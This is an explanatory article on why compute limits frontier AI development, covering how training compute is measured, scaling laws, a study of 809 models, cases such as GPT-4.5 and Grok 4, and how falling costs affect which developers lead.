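# Compute as a bottleneck for frontier AI, and why so few organisations have it

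## Compute: what it is and how it is counted

Compute is the computation available or used for artificial intelligence. The word can refer to a stock (the chips a company has, and their speed) or to an amount used (the number of arithmetic operations that went into a particular model). Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given date, takes a great deal of compute, and a small number of companies in a few countries control most of the supply. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the organisations that build these models.

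Many people who write about AI policy treat compute as the field's bottleneck, meaning that a shortage of it limits output and adding more of the other inputs helps little. If they are right, access to chips decides who can build frontier AI. Some go further and compare AI chips to the plutonium or highly enriched uranium needed to make a nuclear weapon. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) has an appendix on the comparison with uranium. These claims are about amounts of compute, and published amounts come in four units that are easy to confuse.

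### What an AI chip does

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights. A computer produces an output by combining the weights with an input through multiplication and addition. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Almost all of the work is the same simple arithmetic repeated over huge tables of numbers. Most steps do not depend on each other, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do thousands at once.

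CSET's *AI Chips*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, defines an AI chip as a processor that gains speed and efficiency on AI calculations at the expense of other calculations. The main examples are Nvidia's GPUs (descendants of graphics chips), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, and it is the source of most public numbers on compute.

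### Operations and speed

The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one multiplication or addition of decimal numbers. A training run, the computation that produces a model from data, has a size in total FLOP. A chip has a speed in FLOP per second. (Some writers shorten the speed to "FLOPS", so that a capital S is all that separates a rate from an amount.)

The size of a training run depends mainly on how many weights the model has and how much data it processes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with a trillion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its weights on each token, only those are counted.

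The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary, as it stood in September 2026, is the one behind Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), at approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP. How long does that take? The usual yardstick is the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, from an industry research firm, gives its top speed as 989 teraFLOP per second, or about 10^15 operations, on 16-bit numbers. Real training runs fall well short of that, because the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. In SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025), H100s training a model the size of GPT-3 reached 34% of the listed speed in January 2024 and 54% in December, with better software and no change of hardware. Forty per cent is a fair middle value, and it gives about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip. Then:

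- on 100,000 chips, 5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^5 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days;
- on 1,000 chips, a hundred times as long, or about 40 years.

The first case is realistic, because Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's data centre, reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The second is absurd, and training runs stop being worthwhile long before 40 years. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a rival who starts later with better ones will finish before a developer who began a very long run. Epoch AI estimated that the longest run worth doing is about nine months, with a plausible range of six to fourteen. Fitting Grok 4's total into nine months would take at least 53,000 H100s at the same efficiency, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 11,000.

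The gap between those two chip counts matters because outsiders are unsure how large the latest runs are. Developers rarely publish totals. Epoch AI estimates compute from the number of weights and the amount of data where it knows them, and otherwise from a model's test scores. Its figure for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus comes from test scores and is labelled "low-precision". There may be runs larger than Grok 4's that nobody outside has measured. In the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov guessed 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

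In December 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stated that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had pushed the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and in many cases far less (covered in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for a few much larger models, while using a lower working figure than before, 3 × 10^26 FLOP, for Anthropic's Fable 5.0. Grok 4 is still the largest run with a published estimate, but it is a poor guide to how much compute a typical frontier model takes.

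*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that training has two stages: pretraining, in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. According to backslashN, McCandlish's figure covers both. Comparing two totals can mislead if either leaves out a stage.

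### Why the chips must be linked

A cluster is a set of chips that runs as one system. The same chips in separate offices could not do its work, partly because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they fill 810 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80, so storing the weights alone takes eleven chips. Training also needs memory for working data. Meta used 16,000 H100s to train the model.

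The other reason is that training goes in steps. In each step, groups of chips process different portions of the data and calculate how each weight should change, then pool their results and update the weights. The next step can't start until the slowest group has finished, and pooling the results sends an enormous amount of data across the network each time. Inside a server of eight H100s, a chip can send 450 gigabytes a second to its neighbours. Its link to the rest of the cluster carries 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) a second, a ninth as much. Developers therefore usually put the chips close together in one large data centre, though a run can extend over several sites if the engineers accept the delays or find ways around them.

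### Capacity and power

Companies own a mix of old and new chips from different designers, so a count in H100-equivalents weights each chip by its speed instead of treating them all alike. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines the unit by listed speed on 8-bit numbers. An H100 does 1,979 teraFLOP per second, and a chip with twice that speed counts as two H100-equivalents.

Companies themselves more often talk about electricity. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Division gives some 1,100 watts for each. An installed H100 draws more than that, about 1,450 watts with its share of the server and other computing equipment, and the difference comes from newer chips in the fleet:

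| Chip | Watts per installed chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 1,453 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 826 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 1,327 |

A gigawatt supplies about 690,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s, and 1.2 million if they are GB200s, so Epoch AI does not use one fixed rate to convert power into compute. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, with a short delay for installation. OpenAI's power grew about ninefold in two years, while its computing capacity grew about 17-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Using gigawatts as a stand-in for compute therefore underestimates growth.

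Gigawatts are ambiguous in a second way, because they can mean the power drawn by the computing equipment or by the whole site, including cooling, which is 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI meant the computing equipment alone, and puts the chance that it meant the whole site at 10%. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on rented computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the estimate based on gigawatts.

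### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Numerical precision comes first, because it can double or halve the chip time that a given FLOP total represents. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and as a rough rule a chip works twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. The Grok 4 example above assumed 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic, at the 39.5% of listed speed that SemiAnalysis recorded for that format in late 2024, the same 5 × 10^26 operations would take 74 days instead of 145.

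Memory matters most for inference, which means running a finished model. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights at 8 bits each and just fits on one H100. To write each new token, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory, which takes 21 milliseconds at the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic, about two operations per weight, would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at full speed. The chip's FLOP rating is therefore nearly irrelevant unless the operator serves many users at once and uses each read of the weights for all of them.

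Measurements support this. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two generations of Nvidia systems running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model. The newer system's measured performance per dollar reached 2.31 times that of the older one, largely because its extra memory allowed arrangements of the model that did not fit on the older system. Its specifications are 1.5 times as good and it costs 1.2 times as much, which would suggest only 1.25 times the performance per dollar.

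*Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) proposes a measure for Epoch AI that includes memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold (Li, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*). Epoch AI still estimates each company's chips mainly in H100-equivalents, a rough guide for inference that probably understates the advantage of companies with the newest chips.

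### Training runs, experiments and inference

A fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, busy for a year at the efficiency assumed above, would perform about 2.2 × 10^28 operations, enough for 44 training runs the size of Grok 4's. OpenAI did not use its fleet this way, because large training runs compete for the same chips with experiments and inference. Experiments are the many smaller runs in which researchers test ideas before committing to a big one, and inference for customers runs continuously.

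Epoch AI finds that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and the other half to research and training. In 2024 the research share was higher, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, one very large training run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which Epoch AI's Josh You calls "pretty irresponsible". A developer's largest training run is therefore usually far smaller than its total capacity would allow.

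### Owning, renting and using

Saying that an organisation "has" compute can mean that it owns the chips, rents time on them (often under a contract of several years), or uses them for its own work, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google owns an enormous fleet of chips, but Google DeepMind gets only part of it, and the rest serves other Google products and outside customers. The same building can be listed under two companies. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

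Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, using capacity that could equal as much as a quarter of what OpenAI uses directly. OpenAI may be unable to move those chips to research, so counting them as OpenAI's could overstate what it can train. Ownership figures also include chips that are not yet running, since chips can wait months between sale and first use. Epoch AI assumes that only about 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running.

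Counting chips by user instead of by owner can change how concentrated the supply looks. The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each holder's percentage share. It runs from near 0, for many small holders, to 10,000 for a single one. Suppose four companies own 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of all chips. The index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the largest company rents all its chips to four developers in equal parts, and the others use their own, the shares by user are 30 per cent, 20 per cent and five of 10 per cent. The index falls to 1,800, although ownership has not changed.

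Squaring the shares gives large holders most of the weight, which helps when the data on small ones are poor. But if the holders of the last 30 per cent are unknown, they could add anything from almost nothing, if there are thousands of them, to 900 points, if there is only one.

### The other inputs

Compute is useful only in combination with data and algorithms, which Sastry and colleagues name as the other two technical inputs to AI. All three require skilled people. Data is what a model learns from. Algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure that trains it. Unlike chips, data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost once they exist.

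The inputs can also partly substitute for each other, since a better method reaches the same capability with less compute. Sastry and colleagues give the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, as an example of what skilled people contribute. Its inventors worked with about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had.

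## The argument that compute decides who leads

People who call compute decisive can mean any of four things:

1. Necessity: nobody can build a frontier model without a large amount of compute.
2. Sufficiency: anybody with enough compute can build one.
3. Scarcity: compute is in shorter supply than data, good methods or skilled people, so it is what holds developers back.
4. Ranking: the developer with more compute has the better model.

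Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a frontier model could require a lot of compute even if the developer with the most compute doesn't always have the best model. The claims also call for different evidence. A poor model from a company with a huge cluster counts against the claim that compute is sufficient, but only a frontier model trained on very little compute could refute the claim that it is necessary. Evidence of scarcity should come from what companies give up for lack of chips. Testing the claim about ranking requires comparing developers at the same date, which is harder than comparing this year's models with those of three years ago.

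The usual argument is for ranking, and it goes roughly like this:

1. More training compute gives better models.
2. The gain is predictable, so a developer can buy it with some confidence.
3. A rival with less compute can't make up the difference with better methods, data or people.
4. So the developers with the most compute lead.

### Scaling laws

The idea behind premise 1 is older than today's language models. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods able to use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton was comparing whole families of methods over decades, so we can't tell from his argument which of two companies with similar methods will win.

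A year later, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) quantified the idea by measuring loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Loss fell along smooth power laws as models, data and compute grew, over more than seven orders of magnitude in scale.

The version that most researchers now start from comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted a formula to more than 400 models:

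L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- A and B are constants that set how much loss comes from having too small a model and too little data.
- The exponents a and b set how fast those two losses shrink as N and D grow.

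As a rule of thumb, training compute is C ≈ 6ND, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model (N) and more data (D). The loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). Since a and b are about equal, both should grow with the square root of compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much data.

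The DeepMind team used this to build Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. GPT-3 and other earlier models had only one or two tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the mistake of training on too little data partly to the 2020 paper, which extrapolated from the early stages of training instead of finished runs. Correcting it gave developers better models for the same compute, so the best-known scaling law is a small piece of evidence against premise 3.

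*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula with a = b = 0.353, E = 1.87, A = 521 and B = 1,488. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the A term is 0.078 and the B term is 0.077. The loss is about 2.02, of which 0.155 is reducible with more compute. With ten times the compute, N and D each grow by the square root of ten, and both terms shrink by a factor of 10^(0.353/2), or 1.5. The reducible loss falls to 0.104.

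Ten times the compute therefore removes only about a third of the reducible loss. Halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute, and removing nine tenths of it takes about 470,000 times. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise notes that small exponents mean huge increases in compute can bring modest reductions in loss. Premise 1 still holds, but it gives the organisations with the most compute less of an advantage than it seems to. A rival with a tenth of the compute has a reducible loss 1.5 times as high, a gap that better methods might close.

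Premise 2 holds within limits. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to low-compute training runs and used them to predict 112 high-compute ones. Its own formula missed by 0.6% on average and the Chinchilla formula by about 2.3%. The Chinchilla error is almost as large as the 2.6% reduction in total loss from ten times the compute in the example above. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula became less accurate the further it extrapolated.

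The advice on how to split a compute budget between model size and training data is better supported. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the original constants but not the main result, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports a nearly constant ratio of tokens to parameters.

Buyers care more about whether a model can do useful work than about how low its loss is. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025), published by Epoch AI, found that scores on two benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rise with compute, but also that newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that general ability correlates strongly with both training compute and release date. A simple chart of scores against compute will therefore overstate the effect of compute, because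 better methods produced some of the gains.

### A test on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to pull the two apart. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They calculated compute as 6ND and estimated this regression:

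ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the score, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which keeps the predicted score from exceeding 100%. β₀ is a constant, and β is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute C. The other terms cover everything besides compute: δ for the period in which the model came out (methods the whole field shares), ν for the developer (its "secret sauce"), and ε for anything specific to the individual model.

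The estimate of β is 0.79. If a model scores 50%, its odds are 1 to 1. Ten times the compute would multiply those odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2, which would raise the score to about 69%. Another factor of ten would raise it to about 83%.

Dividing the other effects by the same coefficient, 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, converts them into equivalent amounts of compute. The latest models score 0.69 log-odds higher than the earliest ones after controlling for compute and developer. That is equivalent to 0.88 tenfold increases, so shared progress over the roughly two years of data had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute.

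For the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B with a score of 30.2%, and the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with 84.6%. By their figures, training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two. The gain of 2.5 log-odds breaks down as follows (the parts are rounded):

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
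| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 |

By this calculation, compute more than explains the improvement. It accounts for 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later model's, figures the study's abstract rounds to 80–90%. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute than its rivals.

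Over all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, or 45% among the ten major developers. Both results can be right, because a 5,000-fold difference in compute outweighs other factors, while two rivals in the same year differ by much less. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. A developer with ten times its rival's compute could therefore lose the whole advantage to ordinary variation between models.

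Below the frontier, compute matters still less. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to pass 15% on the test was Google's Flan UL2, which took 10^23.1 FLOP to train. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later passed 15% with 10^21.4 FLOP, a fiftieth as much. The reduction is close to 8,000-fold if smaller developers are included. Microsoft's models perform as if they had 60 times the compute of a small developer's models, and DeepSeek's perform as if they had 2.3 times.

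These savings depend on compute more than they seem to. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and then training the smaller model to imitate the original. The 10^21.4 FLOP covers only the imitation training, and excludes the compute needed to train the larger model first.

### How far to trust the 80–90% figure

The frontier result rests on two models, and there are problems with both. Llama 2 70B had the best score in the study's data for 2022–23, but GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, was clearly better. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 25 times as much as Llama 2 70B.

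The study takes its compute figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10^27) FLOP, from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the chips' listed speed, that makes 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, between a thirtieth and a seventh of the study's figure. Frontier compute therefore grew perhaps 6- to 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. At 0.79 log-odds for each factor of ten, that growth would add 0.6 to 1.1, well below 2.9. An inflated compute figure would also make GPT-4.5 look inefficient, so it may explain much of the −1.3 in the table.

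Because the figures for closed models were unreliable, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depended on LifeArchitect.ai. They still found that compute was the main source of progress at the frontier. But the top model in that version is DeepSeek V3, which the study lists at 10^25.8 FLOP, and this looks like a mistake. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. Training compute is usually estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. With 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if only the weights in use are counted, and the study's figure if all of them are.

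The difference is 18-fold, which changes the conclusion. DeepSeek V3 scored 73.2% with about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At the study's rate, compute accounts for roughly a quarter of DeepSeek V3's improvement over the older model.

Extra compute also raises scores less for models that already use a lot of it. Among the major developers' models, the coefficient is 1.10 for the half with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. With 0.47, ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to 61% instead of 69%. Part of this could be an artefact, because errors in the compute estimates flatten the slope and are probably worst for the large closed models.

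The study's estimates are also too imprecise to rank the leading developers by their methods. Among the larger models, the estimated effects for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI range from 2.45 to 2.83, a difference of 0.38, with standard errors of 0.22 to 0.35.

The data stop in March 2025 and come mainly from one test, although a second test, on difficult mathematics, gives compute a similar share at the frontier (73–75%). They cover pretraining and whatever fine-tuning developers disclosed. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data don't include the compute these models use at run time. When these models are included, training compute accounts for less of the progress at the frontier but remains the largest factor.

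This omission has become more serious with time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the pace of progress nearly doubled starting in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models began to rise. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes models that keep improving when given more run-time compute than they ever used on a task in training.

The study is good evidence that compute has a large effect on average and that methods differ enormously in how well they use it, but the 80–90% figure is too fragile to support premise 3. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods help only at large scale. A rival with few chips gains little from those methods, which may be a better reason to believe premise 3.

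### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4

Three models from 2025 are awkward for anyone who thinks that the biggest training run wins.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after what was probably its largest training run to that date. Many people found the model disappointing. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI itself thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that 3.6 updated, was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. By the cluster estimate above, GPT-4.5 used 3 to 16 times as much compute.

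GPT-5 followed in August. It very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and was better at many useful tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This was possible because of advances in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which reinforcement learning takes place. Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to improve models with more post-training, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

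Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the new techniques could produce a model that matches it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training material, and faced pressure from competitors. OpenAI instead used a smaller model that was cheaper to train, and reported a record 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs (*Introducing GPT-5 for developers*). Opinions outside the company were less enthusiastic. Wildeford's *GPT-5* described a consensus among experienced testers that the model was an incremental improvement.

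Grok 4 is the clearest example of compute getting a company to the frontier but not into the lead. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent about $490 million on Grok 4's training run, the largest with a published estimate. Testers did not find the model markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both of which probably took less compute. Andrew Lohn of CSET told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Still, the method brought a company founded in 2023 level with much more experienced rivals, which is a good part of what we would expect if compute were sufficient.

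One can defend the scaling argument by pointing out that premise 1 concerns averages, so a few disappointing models can't refute it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) warns against reading much into the single best model at a given level of compute, because that depends heavily on how many models people trained and how hard they searched for good settings. But this defence undermines the conclusion that compute decides who leads. The leader is by definition the developer of the single best model, so if single models are mostly noise around the trend, compute is a poor guide to who leads.

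The pattern also extends beyond three models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold in total. Yet most of the best models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI, which names Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but did not clearly beat its competitors' best models.

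In 2026 Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who suspects the cause was larger or better pretraining and guesses that it used 10^27 FLOP. He bases the guess on Anthropic's total supply of compute, so it can't show that a bigger run caused the leap.

### From single runs to whole companies

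Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. This suggests a better version of the argument, in which a company's total supply of compute matters more than the size of any one run.

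In this form, the claim that compute is necessary looks fairly safe, although a single competitive training run can take less compute than Grok 4's price suggests. DeepSeek V3 came within about 11 percentage points of GPT-4.5 on MMLU-Pro with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, which about 11,000 H100s can supply in nine months. Dozens of companies could easily get that many chips, though a university department could not. But Anthropic had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025.

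The claim that compute is scarce also has good support. You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. Companies put off runs of that size largely because they couldn't spare the chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* forecast in 2024 that there would be enough data by 2030 for runs of at least 6 × 10^28 FLOP, over a hundred times Grok 4's total, so data did not look like the tighter limit. In November 2026, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But compute was never the only thing in short supply, since OpenAI was also short of time and post-training data for GPT-5.

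The argument is weakest at explaining how the leading developers rank. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimates put OpenAI first with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind second with 1.58 million and Anthropic third with 1.19 million. Eleven months later, the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2. SpaceXAI, which had carried out the largest known training run, was probably fifth in compute. SpaceX has since begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google, which would be odd if chips were enough to produce the best model.

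Anthropic may have narrowed the gap since those estimates. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You (2026) found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year. But Anthropic has been buying more compute in response to demand for models it had already built, so leading can be a cause of having more compute as well as a result of it.

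A proper test of whether compute decides who leads would compare each leading model's training compute with its abilities, but outsiders don't have the compute figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly survey by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, found that training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Ritchie pointed out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (December 2026) that no developer had published the figure for any of the leading models on *Our World in Data*'s timeline. Nearly all of those from the past year lacked even a rough outside estimate, and the estimates for other models can be off by a factor of 30.

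Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their test scores. When it checked this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by 2.2-fold on average. They are a sensible way to fill gaps in a database, but they can't help settle whether compute determines test scores, because Epoch AI derives them by assuming that it does.

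## Doing more with less compute

The main objection to treating compute as decisive is that better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. On this view, a lead in compute erodes because much poorer developers can do within a few years what the richest can do today.

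As costs fall, a poorer developer can get a model as good as GPT-4 just by waiting. Waiting doesn't necessarily bring it closer to having the best model in the world, because the leaders have the same methods, or better ones, and more chips to use them on.

### How fast costs fall

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. It compares the lowest cost of reaching each score at different dates, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

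The rate varies widely around this average. Costs fall 7- to 10-fold a year on the games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a lower average of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found a decline of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 25-fold on another.

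Suppose reaching some capability costs $1 billion today, and a company has $10 million to spend. The cost has to fall 100-fold before the company can afford it. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, that takes log 100 ÷ log g years. With g = 13, it takes 1.8 years, so the company could afford the capability in autumn 2028.

But Roodman and Bye measured the cost of using a model, while the billion dollars in this example is the cost of training one. The calculation works only if both costs fall at the same rate, and there are good reasons to think they don't.

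The price customers pay for AI can fall for reasons unrelated to technology, without training becoming any cheaper. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition removes it. Nils H. Lehr, a reader of their article, pointed out that investors may also be subsidising users by covering AI companies' losses.

Developers can also reduce the compute needed to run a model by using more compute to train it. According to an August 2025 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (models whose weights anyone can download), developers of recent models were using 20 times as much data per weight as the Chinchilla scaling law recommends. By the Chinchilla formula, with the constants used in the previous section, such a model can match the loss of an optimally trained one at about a third of the size. It therefore needs about a third as much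 compute to run, but about twice as much to train.

It is safer to start from estimates of training itself. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of 2.83 a year between 2012 and 2023. The shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found in more recent models is close to that, at about 2.7-fold a year. AI chips, meanwhile, have doubled their performance per dollar roughly every two years, or 1.41-fold a year, according to Pilz and colleagues. Multiplying 2.83 by 1.41 gives 4-fold a year, and a much longer wait:

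| Yearly fall in cost | What the rate describes | Wait for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Price of use, on average | 1.8 years |
| 4.7-fold | Price of use, two years after a level is first reached | 3.0 years |
| 4-fold | Cost of training, from algorithms and chips | 3.3 years |

The 4-fold rate may be too low now, because the estimate for algorithms stops in 2023, before reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI estimates that these models gave developers a tenfold saving in pretraining compute. A wait of two to three and a half years seems a reasonable guess for the final training run alone. A company that also had to pay for the experiments behind that run would wait longer.

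### The frontier moves too

Pilz and colleagues argue that falling costs do not remove the leaders' advantage. In their model, an investment of i dollars buys compute b = f_h(i), and that compute yields performance p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

Either improvement lowers the investment needed for a given performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also raises the performance that a given investment buys, which they call the performance effect. A large company will reach a new capability first, followed by a medium-sized one and then an individual. By the time the individual has it, the large company will have a better one.

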